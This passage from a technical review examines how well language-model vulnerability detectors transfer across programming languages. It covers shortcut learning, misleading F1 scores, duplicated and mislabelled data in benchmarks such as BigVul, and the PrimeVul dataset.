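More training data did not guarantee better transfer. The C/C++ dataset had 6,311 vulnerable functions, far more than any other, yet the model trained on it had the second-lowest average. The Python model had the highest average, with only 779 vulnerable functions in its dataset. False alarms may be part of the problem, since *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) attributes errors in new languages to memorised surface cues.

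A labelled sample from the new language helps considerably. Zhang, Le and Babar trained MVD on five languages, then trained it further on data from only a sixth, with a penalty for changing its earlier predictions. In four of six cases, the extended detector beat one trained only on the new language. Its performance on the original languages mostly changed little. For anyone who can collect a few hundred vulnerable functions, this looks like a better option than relying on zero-shot transfer.

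### All six pairs of Java, Python and C++

*Verify Before You Fix* reports zero-shot transfer in both directions between Java, Python and C++. Its dataset has 40,000 files per language, half of them vulnerable. The detector combines a description of each file's structure with a description of its text.

To describe the structure, software parses the file into an abstract syntax tree and translates it into a shared format. This format groups more than 200 language-specific node types into 47 general categories. A function definition gets the same category whether it is in Python, Java or C++. The format also gives the same role to Python's "with" statement and Java's "try-with-resources", which both close a file or connection automatically. A neural network then condenses the tree into 128 numbers by repeatedly combining each node with its neighbours.

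Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small language model, converts the original source code into 1,536 numbers that describe the text. The detector then sets how much weight to give the tree and text descriptions for each file. The table shows F1 for the tree alone, the language model alone and the two combined.

| Trained on | Tested on | Tree only | Language model only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Java | 0.799 | 0.758 | 0.890 |
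| Python | Python | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.884 |
| C++ | C++ | 0.821 | 0.704 | 0.911 |
| Java | Python | 0.552 | 0.682 | 0.744 |
| Java | C++ | 0.529 | 0.702 | 0.769 |
| Python | Java | 0.573 | 0.689 | 0.753 |
| Python | C++ | 0.547 | 0.698 | 0.772 |
| C++ | Java | 0.520 | 0.713 | 0.782 |
| C++ | Python | 0.535 | 0.704 | 0.759 |

The paper's abstract gives the best transfer F1 as 80.12%, but that number is an accuracy.

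On a balanced test set, the combined detector's transfer scores imply a recall of 67% to 71% and a false positive rate of 11% to 14%. If 5% of files were vulnerable in actual use, only about one alarm in four would be correct, even for the best pair.

### The language model did most of the work

In *Verify Before You Fix*, the language model alone transferred better across languages than the shared tree format alone, although the paper credits the tree format as the main reason for the transfer and describes the language model alone as transferring poorly. Averaged over the language pairs, the tree's F1 fell from 0.80 within a language to 0.54 across languages, where its accuracy was 56% to 61%. The language model's F1 fell only from 0.75 to 0.70, with an accuracy of 72% to 74% across languages. On C++ files, the language model did almost as well after training on Java or Python as after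 training on C++.

The paper's main evidence for the tree is an experiment that removed the shared format, which lowered F1 by 23.42% across languages and by 3.79% within a language. The paper elsewhere describes this as a comparison with "language-specific representations", which suggests that the detector still received trees, but in formats that differed between languages. Whether 23.42% means percentage points or a relative change, the reduced detector's cross-language F1 would have been between about 0.53 and 0.62, below the 0.70 of the language model with no tree. The experiment therefore shows that incompatible trees do harm, but it is much weaker evidence that a shared tree makes transfer possible.

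The shared tree seems to help, since the combined detector's F1 was 0.06 to 0.07 higher than the language model's in every pair. Structure is nearly useless alone, but it may help when the text is ambiguous. Most of the transfer probably comes from pretraining, as it did for the package detector Cerebro. Qwen2.5-Coder had already been trained on code in many languages, so only the vulnerability labels were new to it.

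### Some weaknesses have no counterpart in another language

Better models can't close the whole gap, because languages permit different mistakes. C programmers reserve and release memory by hand. If a program keeps using memory after releasing it, an error known as use after free, an attacker may be able to put their own data there. Python manages memory automatically, so ordinary Python code can't contain this flaw, and a training set made only of such code has no examples of it.

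What a detector learns about injection vulnerabilities carries over to other languages much more easily. In SQL injection, a program builds a database query by joining fixed text to the user's input, and an attacker enters text that changes what the query does. The mistake looks similar in Java, Python and JavaScript, and so does the usual fix, which is to send the input to the database separately from the query.

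Researchers disagree about how many types of weakness programming languages share. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness, includes a list of the 25 most dangerous. Zhang, Le and Babar describe the 2023 list as mostly independent of language, except that using a null pointer requires a language with pointers and code injection requires an interpreted language. This seems to overstate the overlap, because the list also includes use after free and reading or writing beyond the end of a memory block, which Python and JavaScript normally prevent. Shu and colleagues distinguish more sharply between languages, describing memory corruption as typical of C and C++, and injection and faulty business logic as typical of languages like Python.

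Even with joint training, accuracy could vary with the type of weakness. CodeT5P correctly classified 48% of functions in the general memory-buffer error category and 79% of those in the faulty authentication category. The fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 79% and 77% on the same two categories. CodeT5P's low accuracy on memory errors may explain why it was close to chance on C and C++.

A detector's average score on a new language depends on how common each type of weakness is in the test set. Suppose a detector trained on Python catches 80% of injection flaws in C++ and 10% of memory errors. If injection flaws make up 80% of the test set and memory errors the other 20%, its recall is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66%. If the proportions are reversed, the same detector's recall is 24%.

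This makes the results of *Verify Before You Fix* harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 20% of its samples to balance the data across SQL injection, command injection, path traversal (tricking a program into opening the wrong file) and insecure deserialization (rebuilding objects from untrusted data). None of these vulnerabilities depends on managing memory by hand, so the synthetic samples probably made transfer easier. The two models may also have written in a similar style in all three languages.

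The other 80% of the samples came from existing datasets, and the paper doesn't break down its transfer scores by type of weakness. The detector trained on Java did slightly better on C++ than on Python. That would be surprising if memory errors made up much of the C++ test set, because Java and Python both manage memory automatically. Either memory errors were uncommon in that set, or the detector relied partly on cues other than the weakness.

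Testing each weakness separately would avoid this problem. *Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection in Low-Resource Smart Contracts Through Solidity-Only Training* (2026) does this for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. It trains one classifier on Solidity code for each of three weaknesses, then applies each classifier unchanged to Vyper, a language with much less labelled data.

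### Languages that researchers have barely tested

*Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) notes that most vulnerability research covers only C and C++. The study trained separate detectors for six languages, counting C and C++ as one, and tested each on code in the same language that was more recent than its training code. The results therefore show performance before any loss from transfer to another language. The table gives the model with the highest F1 for each language.

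| Language | Samples used | F1 | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 100,000 | 0.70 | 71% | 31% |
| Java | 8,387 | 0.69 | 71% | 34% |
| Go | 6,283 | 0.55 | 73% | 6% |
| Python | 7,568 | 0.53 | 60% | 40% |
| C/C++ | 20,060 | 0.43 | 39% | 30% |
| PHP | 28,257 | 0.38 | 44% | 13% |

The models have their highest recall and lowest false positive rate on Go, although the study concludes from the F1 scores that they struggle with it. F1 is low on Go because only about 6% of the Go test samples were vulnerable, compared with about half for JavaScript.

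Scores for a single language also vary widely between studies. In *Early Comparative Evaluation of Transformer Models for Multilingual Software Vulnerability Detection*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained CodeBERT on 1,562 JavaScript samples from CVEfixes, a public collection of vulnerability repairs, and got 54% accuracy. The 2024 study used the same model with far more samples from the same collection and got 71%. That gap is larger than many of the gaps between languages. Naseer and colleagues also found accuracy close to chance on Python and PHP, and 72% to 74% on HTML, but the HTML result came from only 285 samples.

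Some languages have too little data for a firm result. The MVD dataset contains 151 vulnerable TypeScript functions, of which about 15 were available for testing. The shared tree format in *Verify Before You Fix* covers ten languages, but the transfer tests use only three.

None of these studies tests zero-shot transfer to Go, PHP, Rust, Ruby, Kotlin, Swift or shell scripts. Rust would be especially useful to test. Shu and colleagues cite research finding that vulnerabilities in Rust's package registry mainly concern memory, as many do in C, but the two languages' syntax is quite different. Training a detector on C and testing it on Rust could help show whether it has learned to recognize the weakness or only the syntax around it.

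## What do detectors learn that fails to carry over?

Detectors learn surface features that happen to accompany vulnerable code in their training data, such as a function's size or its resemblance to code with a known flaw. These shortcuts predict the label in the training data but aren't what makes the code vulnerable, so they can fail on code from elsewhere. The clearest evidence comes from tests within C and C++. One detailed experiment across languages found far more false alarms, but it doesn't establish which shortcuts caused them. All of this evidence concerns vulnerabilities, but package detectors can learn shortcuts too, such as the file names that Lopatkin and colleagues' rebuilt version of Cerebro relied on.

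### Training on C and C++, testing on Java

In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a team at China Telecom fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, on C and C++ programs and tested them mainly on Java.

The training programs came from the Juliet Test Suite, a synthetic collection from the US standards agency NIST. Each case demonstrates one type of weakness with both flawed and correct code. Some original function names and comments reveal which code is flawed, so the team replaced the names and deleted the comments. The small training set had about 3,100 samples, covering only the simplest version of each case. The full set had about 70,700 samples and included versions that place the same flaws in more complicated code.

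The team tested on the OWASP Benchmark, which has 2,740 Java programs (1,415 vulnerable and 1,325 harmless) in 11 categories of weakness. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Recall | FPR | Recall minus FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.830 | 0.763 | 0.067 | 0.653 |
| Small set | 0.948 | 0.866 | 0.082 | 0.688 |
| Full set, one pass | 0.960 | 0.955 | 0.005 | 0.673 |
| Full set, two passes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.681 |

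Recall minus FPR measures how well a detector separates the two classes. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags samples at random, because its recall and FPR are then equal. Qwen3-8B barely separated the classes before training, and after two passes through the full set it flagged every program. Llama was close to flagging every program even without training, when it flagged 99.4% of harmless ones. After training on the small set, it still flagged 98.3% of them.

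### Why F1 hid the false alarms

F1 stayed between 0.65 and 0.69 while the false positive rate rose from 76% to 100%. The reason is easier to see when F1 is written in terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

F1 doesn't count harmless programs that the detector correctly passes. A detector that flags all 2,740 samples catches all 1,415 malicious ones and raises 1,325 false alarms, so its F1 is 2,830 / 4,155, or 0.681.

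The untrained model caught 1,175 vulnerable programs, missed 240 and raised 1,011 false alarms, so its F1 was 2,350 / 3,601, or 0.653. Flagging every program would add 314 false alarms but remove all 240 misses, raising F1 to 0.681. Choosing by F1 would therefore favor a method that ignores the code. The best F1 in the table, 0.688, is only 0.007 above the score for flagging everything.

Shu and colleagues' balanced test set had the same problem. Flagging every sample as vulnerable gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of samples that are vulnerable. This is about 0.67 on a balanced set, but below 0.10 when only 5% of samples are vulnerable.

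### The same model reading syntax trees

The team then tested whether the false alarms depended on how the code was represented. They converted each Java program into an abstract syntax tree, wrote the tree out as text, and gave that text to the Qwen3-8B model trained on the small set of ordinary source code. They did not retrain the model.

The model's false positive rate (FPR) fell from 0.866 to 0.583, but its recall also fell, from 0.948 to 0.723. The tree format did not help by itself, since the untrained model flagged 99.9% of harmless programs in that format. Training on trees did not help by itself either, since a model trained and tested on them had an FPR of 0.995.

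The model raised 1,147 false alarms on ordinary text. When it took trees as input instead, 427 of these disappeared and 53 new ones appeared. The team suggests flagging a program only when the model classifies it as malicious in both formats. That filter would still flag 720 of the 1,325 harmless programs (54%), and its recall would be at most 0.723.

Much of the improvement came from the model flagging less code, whether malicious or benign. Recall minus FPR rose only from 0.08 to 0.14. Randomly discarding 24% of the original alarms would also have lowered recall to 0.723, and it would have lowered the FPR to 0.66, achieving about three-quarters of the reduction in FPR.

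Even the remaining quarter may not be a real gain. A fairer comparison would keep the ordinary text and raise the score a program needs to be flagged. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, a common simplification, this would have given a recall of about 0.77 at an FPR of 0.583, better than the recall of 0.723 the model achieved with trees. The team does not report such a comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that trees helped the model tell vulnerable code from harmless code.

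The team repeated the test on 1,108 Python programs, of which 420 were vulnerable.

| Qwen3-8B on Python | Recall | FPR | Recall minus FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, reading text | 0.893 | 0.703 | 0.190 |
| Small C/C++ set, reading text | 0.976 | 0.858 | 0.118 |
| Small C/C++ set, reading trees | 0.698 | 0.554 | 0.144 |

The untrained model separated the classes best. Training on C and C++ made it worse at classifying Python code, and switching to trees recovered only part of the lost performance.

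### Did the model memorise function names?

The team thinks this happened because fine-tuning taught the model to treat certain C and C++ function names and idioms as signs of a vulnerability. Harmless Java code often contains similar names, which causes false positives. In a syntax tree, the names are surrounded by much longer, nested text, so the model reacts to them differently.

The best evidence for this is that trees reduced false positives far more for some weaknesses than for others. For weak random numbers, where the name of the random-number generator can reveal the answer, the false positive rate fell from 0.771 to 0.244. For command injection, it fell only from 0.992 to 0.888. In Python, the rate for weak random numbers was 0.052 before training, 0.562 after it, and 0.052 again when the trained model was given trees. Training seems to have added false alarms that trees then removed.

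But several of the team's own results are hard to square with memorised names:

- The small training set contained only six samples on weak random numbers, out of about 3,100. That is very little from which to memorise names, yet this category accounts for 145 of the net 374 false alarms that trees removed in Java.
- The names are still in the trees. The team also measured how many words the two languages' programs share, and this predicted almost none of the variation between categories in how much the FPR changed (R² = 0.013).
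- Most of the false alarms were there before training. About 93% of the untrained model's false alarms persisted, and they make up roughly 82% of the trained model's total.
- False alarms also rose in categories that the training data did not cover. On insecure cookies, recall went from 0.083 to 0.972 and the FPR from 0 to 0.807.

The cookie result suggests a simpler explanation, which the team also considers, that fine-tuning made the model more likely to answer "vulnerable" in general. Memorised names may still matter in some categories, but it's hard to tell how much. For the tree test in Java, the paper breaks down only false alarms by category, and trees may also have lowered recall in those categories.

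Trees also removed some useful cues. On 40 harmless Java programs that use strong encryption, false alarms rose from 4 to 19, even though the trees still contained the name of the encryption method.

### The missing same-language control

The team does not report how the fine-tuned models did on held-out C and C++ programs. Without that result, readers cannot tell how much performance the models lost when applied to Java, or whether they had learned to find the flaws in Juliet at all.

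The dataset changed along with the language. The Java programs came from a different collection, and 5 of their 11 weakness categories have no counterpart in the training data. Juliet also has a Java version, so the team could have changed the language without changing the collection.

The team argues that the change of dataset is an unlikely cause, because the tree test gave similar false positive rates on Java and Python, 0.583 and 0.554. This argument isn't very convincing. The two test sets share ten categories of weakness and both consist of small programs written for benchmarking, so one would expect similar rates if the type of test set were the cause.

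*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of real C and C++ code, is the closest thing to a control. The study fine-tuned five models, including Qwen3-8B, on vulnerable functions mixed with unrelated normal ones. It then tested each model on two kinds of harmless function: unrelated normal functions and formerly vulnerable functions that programmers had patched. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results.

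| Training | Harmless code in the test | Recall | FPR | Recall minus FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unrelated | 27.2% | 20.0% | 7 points |
| Verdicts only | Unrelated | 84.4% | 22.8% | 62 points |
| Verdicts only | Patched | 97.5% | 94.4% | 3 points |
| Verdicts and reasoning | Unrelated | 61.2% | 26.7% | 35 points |
| Verdicts and reasoning | Patched | 63.4% | 59.7% | 4 points |

Fine-tuning clearly can teach this model to separate vulnerable functions from unrelated ones in the same language. The 62-point difference is far larger than the Juliet-trained model's 8 points on Java. But Huang and colleagues used real code and about 40,000 training functions, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of language either.

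### Vulnerable functions and their patches

In Huang and colleagues' tests, the model flagged nearly every patched function, although the flaw was gone. Its F1 was still 0.727, about what a program that flagged everything would have scored. The model may have learned to recognise the kind of function in which flaws occur, such as one that parses files or copies memory. Such a detector would do well at telling flawed functions from unrelated code but fail to tell them from their repaired versions.

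But the 94.4% is probably too high. Both tests were supposed to use the same set of vulnerable functions, so recall should have been about the same in both. It was 97% in the patched-code test and 84% in the other. The most likely explanation is that the researchers split the two datasets into training and test sets separately. About 90% of the vulnerable functions in the patched-code test would then have been in the model's training set. If the model caught 99% of those and 84% of the rest, its recall would be 97.5%, close to the reported figure. During training, it would also have seen near-copies of most of the patched functions, labelled as vulnerable.

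Another test found the same weakness. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on vulnerable functions and their patched versions, the model caught 72% of the vulnerable functions but also flagged 62% of the patched ones. It did better when the patch had changed more of the code, as one would expect of any detector.

Huang and colleagues also trained the models to explain their verdicts, using example explanations that a larger model, GPT-5.4, wrote after seeing the correct answers. On patched code, this lowered Qwen3-8B's false positive rate from 94% to 60%, which the researchers present as a reduction in shortcut learning. But as in the syntax-tree test, recall fell by almost as much, and the model separated the classes hardly any better. On unrelated code, it separated them much worse.

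Older models had the same problem. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, trained six small models, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, on C functions from the video software FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU. When they replaced the harmless functions in the test set with patched versions of the vulnerable ones, average accuracy fell from 65.7% to 43.4%, with a low of 29.4%.

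Those scores are too low to come only from a failure to tell vulnerable functions from patched ones. A model that gives a function and its patched version the same label is right about one of them, so it scores 50%. To score 29%, it must often label the patched version vulnerable and the original harmless. One possible reason is that patches usually add code, such as a check on the length of an input. If vulnerable functions in the training data tended to be longer than harmless ones, a model that relied on length would be more likely to label the patched version vulnerable.

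### A classifier that only counts

Research on simple measurements of code makes that explanation more plausible. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) built a classifier whose only input is 23 numbers describing each function, such as how many local variables it has, how deeply its loops are nested, and how often it uses pointers.

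They compared this classifier with fine-tuned language models on PrimeVul, a collection of about 225,000 C and C++ functions, fewer than 3% of them vulnerable. F1 is more informative here because a detector that flags every function would score only about 5%.

| Detector | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 20.7% |
| The 23 counts | 7 million | 20.3% |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 6.7 billion | 18.6% |
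| StarCoder 2 | 7.2 billion | 17.1% |
| Random guessing | – | 4.4% |

Using only the number of local variables gave more than 90% of the F1 achieved with all 23 counts. Adding the counts to the language models changed their F1 by less than 0.14 points on average, so the counts contained little that the models weren't already using.

Two detectors can get equal scores using different information, so Weissberg and colleagues ran a more direct test. They took real changes that programmers had made to each function and measured how well changes in the counts predicted changes in a model's score. The counts explained 42% of the variation in score changes for UniXcoder, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul, all small models. This is good evidence that the small models depend partly on size and complexity, or on something closely related. It isn't proof, because a real edit changes many things at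 once.

For the two models with about 7 billion parameters, the counts explained almost nothing. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that these models use other simple features, since they should have scored better if they analyzed the code more deeply. This is reasonable, but Weissberg and colleagues did not identify any such features.

A detector that depends on size and complexity would have trouble in a new language, because the same task may take 40 lines in C and 10 in Python. A line count that is typical of vulnerable code in one language may be rare in the other. None of these studies tests this directly.

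### Edits that don't change what the code does

Researchers can also find shortcuts by changing a function's text without changing its behaviour. A detector that responds to the flaw itself should classify the function the same way before and after the change. Risse and Böhme tested their six models with eleven kinds of edit, including renaming and reordering parts of a function. The table gives average accuracy on the FFmpeg and QEMU functions.

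| Edits in training | Edits in the test | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | One kind | −2.5 points |
| The same kind | One kind | −0.7 points |
| A different kind | One kind | −3.2 points |

The models averaged 65.7% before the edits, and always answering "harmless" would have scored about 54%. The 2.5-point loss therefore removed roughly a fifth of the models' advantage over that baseline.

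The result in the last row matters most for whether a detector carries over. Training on edited code made the models resistant to the edits they had seen, but not to others. They had apparently learned to ignore one irrelevant feature without getting any better at recognising the flaw. Training on a random mixture of the other edits recovered part of the lost performance, so more varied training data helps somewhat.

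Risse and Böhme's models date from 2020 to 2022, but newer models have a similar weakness. The same sort of edits lowered F1 by 4 to 7 points in Huang and colleagues' five fine-tuned models. The versions also trained on written reasoning lost about 1 point at most, but they started from lower scores.

### Do detectors look at the vulnerable lines?

If a detector has learned to recognise a flaw, the lines that contain the flaw should influence its verdict. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, tested this on CodeBERT, LineVul and a small version of CodeT5. They used several methods to estimate how much each line contributed to a verdict, as a weight from 0 to 1. They then scored how well the weights matched the lines that the dataset marks as vulnerable, from 0 (none of the weight is on those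 lines) to 1 (all of it is).

No detector had an overlap score above 0.14. LineVul and CodeT5 scored only 0.08 to 0.12, despite F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93 on the same test. Pintore and colleagues conclude that the detectors' verdicts depend mostly on lines without a flaw.

In one example from Pintore and colleagues, a C function copies a name with the unsafe function strcpy. CodeBERT correctly flagged the function but gave more weight to other lines than to the strcpy call, including a call to memcpy, another copying function. In its training data, memcpy appeared in 766 vulnerable functions and strcpy in only 36. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate memcpy with vulnerability. The counts alone can't confirm this, because memcpy may be just as common in harmless functions.

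The low overlap scores are also weaker evidence than they appear. The score is the total weight on the vulnerable lines divided by a total that includes the weight on every other line. In the strcpy example, the vulnerable line had a weight of 0.35 and the other lines had a combined weight of 7.39, so the score was 0.35 / 8.39, or 0.04. Even if the vulnerable line had received the maximum weight of 1, with the others unchanged, the score would have been only 0.12. A detector can therefore rank the right line first and still score close to those Pintore and colleagues report.

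There are also good reasons for a detector to use other lines, since whether a copy is dangerous depends on how much memory the program reserved earlier and whether it checked the length. The models also read only the first 510 tokens (short pieces of text) of each function. About 40% of the vulnerable functions were longer, so in some cases the model may never have received the vulnerable line. The study doesn't include a comparison with randomly assigned weights, which would show whether these detectors favour the vulnerable lines at all.

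## How much of a high score comes from leaked, duplicated or mislabelled data?

Leaked, duplicated or mislabelled data probably accounts for most of a high score on the older vulnerability benchmarks. Language models trained on BigVul, a popular collection of C and C++ functions, reach F1 scores of 0.63 to 0.68 on other functions from BigVul. The same models reach only 0.18 to 0.21 when trained and tested on a cleaner collection. Exact copies shared between the training and test sets can explain only a small part of that gap. Wrong labels probably matter more, because a detector gets credit for repeating the mistakes in its training data.

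### Copies and code from the future

If the same function is in both the training and test sets, a detector can memorise its label instead of inferring it from the code. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for such copies in four popular datasets by removing spaces and line breaks, then comparing the vulnerable test functions with every training sample.

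| Collection | Share of test functions with an exact copy in training |
|---|---|
| CVEfixes | 18.9% |
| BigVul | 12.7% |
| DiverseVul | 3.3% |
| Devign | 0.6% |

DiverseVul's developers had already removed duplicates, but they missed functions that differed only in spacing.

Copies at these rates inflate recall by a limited amount. Suppose a detector catches 40% of new vulnerable functions and all of the copied ones. On CVEfixes its measured recall would be 0.189 + 0.811 × 0.4, or about 51%, which is 11 points too high. On BigVul the inflation would be under 8 points.

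Some duplicates have contradictory labels, which lowers scores. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) explain how these contradictions arise in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*. When a programmer fixes one function in a file, the dataset records the unchanged functions around it as harmless. If someone later finds a flaw in one of those functions, the same code enters the dataset again as vulnerable. In one dataset, 15% of the vulnerable samples also appeared as harmless ones.

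Random splits cause a second kind of leakage, which Ding's team call time travel. A detector may be trained on the repaired version of a function and tested on the older, vulnerable version. It may also be trained on one function from a commit (a saved set of changes) and tested on another from the same commit, where the programmer fixed the same flaw in the same way. Neither case counts as an exact copy, so the table understates the leakage by an amount that Ding's team do not measure.

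Testing on a different dataset doesn't necessarily prevent leakage, because the datasets draw on the same public fixes. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, compared seven datasets and found 69.8% of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions in DiverseVul and 27.2% in CVEfixes.

Li's team also report that cleaning cut the seven collections from 304,726 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions to 100,745. Of the 203,981 discarded pairs, 177,842 were BigVul functions that were identical before and after the fix. BigVul labels almost the same number of functions harmless (177,736, by Safdar and colleagues' count), so most of the discarded pairs were probably harmless functions that no fix had touched, not leaked copies. If those pairs are excluded, cleaning removed about 21% of the remaining pairs. Most of these were repeated entries in CVEfixes, which lost 54% of its pairs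 this way.

### Wrong labels

Most datasets get their labels automatically. When a programmer fixes a catalogued flaw, software labels the old version of every function the fix changed as vulnerable. But a fix often changes functions that had no flaw. If a programmer repairs an overflow by adding a size parameter to one function, every function that calls it has to change too, so the old versions of those callers are also labelled vulnerable.

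Two teams manually checked samples of the functions labelled vulnerable. Ding's team drew 50 functions from each collection they checked, but took their figures for BigVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul from an earlier audit by DiverseVul's developers. For *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), Risse, Liu and Böhme drew 100 functions from each of three collections and spent more than 150 hours checking them.

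| Collection | Correct labels, Ding and colleagues | Correct labels, Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 24% | 47% |
| BigVul | 25% | 39% |
| CVEfixes | 52% | – |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% |

The audits disagree considerably, partly because it is hard to judge whether a function is vulnerable. The two researchers who labelled functions for Risse and colleagues agreed on only 82% of them before discussing the rest. But both audits found that at least a third of the functions labelled vulnerable in Devign, BigVul and DiverseVul are not vulnerable.

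The causes of these errors differ between collections. In BigVul, 48% of the wrong labels came from knock-on changes like the extra parameter, and 31% from unrelated edits such as new comments. In Devign, 54% came from commits that did not fix a vulnerability, because its developers had found commits by searching their messages for security-related words.

These label errors are systematic and affect the training and test sets alike, so a detector can raise its score by learning to reproduce them, whereas random errors would lower the score. A simple calculation shows that this must be happening on BigVul. If only 39% of the "vulnerable" labels are correct, a perfect detector, which flags exactly the functions that really are vulnerable, would have 100% precision but a measured recall of 39%, giving an F1 of 2 × 0.39 / 1.39, or 0.56. The best published F1 on BigVul is 0.96. To reach it, a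 detector must flag more than 90% of the functions labelled vulnerable, and more than half of those have no flaw.

### Functions that nobody can judge alone

Risse's team found 81 papers on learned vulnerability detection in leading journals and conferences from 2020 to 2024, and 88% used detectors that classify a single function at a time. To check whether a function's own code is enough to judge it, the team examined a sample of 300 functions. Of these, 151 really were vulnerable, but the team could not confirm any of them without seeing other code.

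In one example, a function divides by an argument named num_splits, so the program crashes if the argument is zero. But the code that calls the function may already rule out zero, and then there is no vulnerability. In each collection, 40% to 47% of the flaws depended on the arguments a function receives, and another 43% to 52% on what other functions do. The team also examined 90 functions labelled harmless, and could invent surrounding code that would make 82 of them vulnerable.

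Missing context limits how accurate a detector of single functions can be, but it doesn't make the detector's output worthless. The team asked whether a reader could be certain, while a detector only has to judge which functions are riskier. For example, dividing by an unchecked argument is riskier than dividing by a checked one.

It does make very high scores suspicious, so Risse's team trained a classifier on word counts alone, without word order, to test how well it could do with almost no information. The last column shows the F1 from flagging every function as vulnerable, calculated from each collection's share of vulnerable functions.

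| Collection | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

On BigVul, a classifier based on word counts achieved most of the best detector's score. On Devign, F1 is not useful because both classifiers scored close to what flagging everything would. Accuracy is more informative, with the word-count classifier reaching 63% and the best detector 68%, compared with about 52% for always answering "harmless". On DiverseVul, word counts did not help at all.

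This shows that a high score on BigVul is no evidence that a detector understands code, though, as Risse's team acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the leading detectors rely on word counts.

### PrimeVul

Ding's team built PrimeVul in 2024 to fix several of these faults. They merged BigVul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and CrossVul, then removed copies, including those that differed only in spacing. They kept a function's "vulnerable" label only if the fix changed no other function, or if the flaw's official description named the function or a file in which the fix changed nothing else. Hand checks found 86% of labels correct under the first rule and 92% under the second. PrimeVul leaves out many flaws whose repair involved several functions, so it over-represents simple fixes.

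The resulting dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. The oldest 80% are for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, and functions from the same commit go in the same set.

Ding's team trained five models on BigVul and on PrimeVul. The last column covers models trained and tested on PrimeVul and gives the share of vulnerable functions each one misses when its threshold is set to flag at most 0.5% of harmless functions.

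| Model | F1, BigVul to BigVul | F1, BigVul to PrimeVul | F1, PrimeVul to PrimeVul | Missed at 0.5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.649 | 0.058 | 0.197 | 89.9% |
| CodeBERT | 0.629 | 0.045 | 0.209 | 88.8% |
| UniXcoder | 0.655 | 0.019 | 0.214 | 89.2% |
| StarCoder 2 | 0.683 | 0.031 | 0.181 | 89.6% |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 0.673 | 0.019 | 0.196 | 91.5% |

The best-known result is the fall in StarCoder 2's F1 score from 0.68 on BigVul to 0.03 on PrimeVul. Its accuracy and F1 on PrimeVul imply that it detected only about 12 of the 695 vulnerable test functions. But that model had been trained on BigVul's labels and older code. After training on PrimeVul, it scored 0.18, which is a fairer measure of what it could learn.

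Part of the remaining gap comes from the rarity of vulnerable functions, not from data quality. They make up 2.7% of PrimeVul's test set and roughly 5% of BigVul, and F1 falls when they are rarer. But this effect is small. UniXcoder's F1 would be about 0.57 at PrimeVul's proportion of vulnerable functions if it kept the recall and false positive rate implied by its BigVul scores, but it actually scored 0.21. Copies, wrong labels and the time-ordered split probably explain most of the rest. Ding and colleagues changed all three at once, so this experiment can't show how much each contributed. PrimeVul also has fewer vulnerable functions for models to learn from.

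At a false positive rate of 0.5%, UniXcoder catches about 11% of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions, and about 37% of the functions it flags are vulnerable. Giving vulnerable functions more weight in training raised its F1 to at most about 0.25, but it still missed around 90% of them at the same false positive rate.

### Pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions

PrimeVul's third test pairs a vulnerable function with its repaired version. The two share at least 80% of their text, and the detector must classify both correctly. After training on PrimeVul, the five models got both right in 1% to 3% of the 564 test pairs. They usually classified both versions as harmless.

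Ding's team prompted GPT-4 to reason step by step, and it labelled both versions correctly in 12.9% of pairs. It called both vulnerable in 54.3% of pairs, called both harmless in 24.5%, and swapped the labels in 8.3%. Random guessing would get about a quarter of pairs right, so Ding's team conclude that GPT-4 did no better than chance.

That comparison is a bit harsh, because a detector that usually gives both versions the same answer will score below 25% even if it has some skill. Subtracting the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct pairs gives recall minus FPR, since pairs that get the same answer twice add equally to both. For GPT-4 the difference is 4.6 points. When it gave the two versions different answers, it was right 61% of the time, which is slightly better than guessing but still useless in practice.

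### Newer models on PrimeVul

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its result shows little about current models. In 2026, Huang and colleagues tested a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a different set of patched functions, and it separated the patched and unpatched versions by only 3 or 4 points. Qwen3-8B is a small model, so its result also shows little about the strongest models available now.

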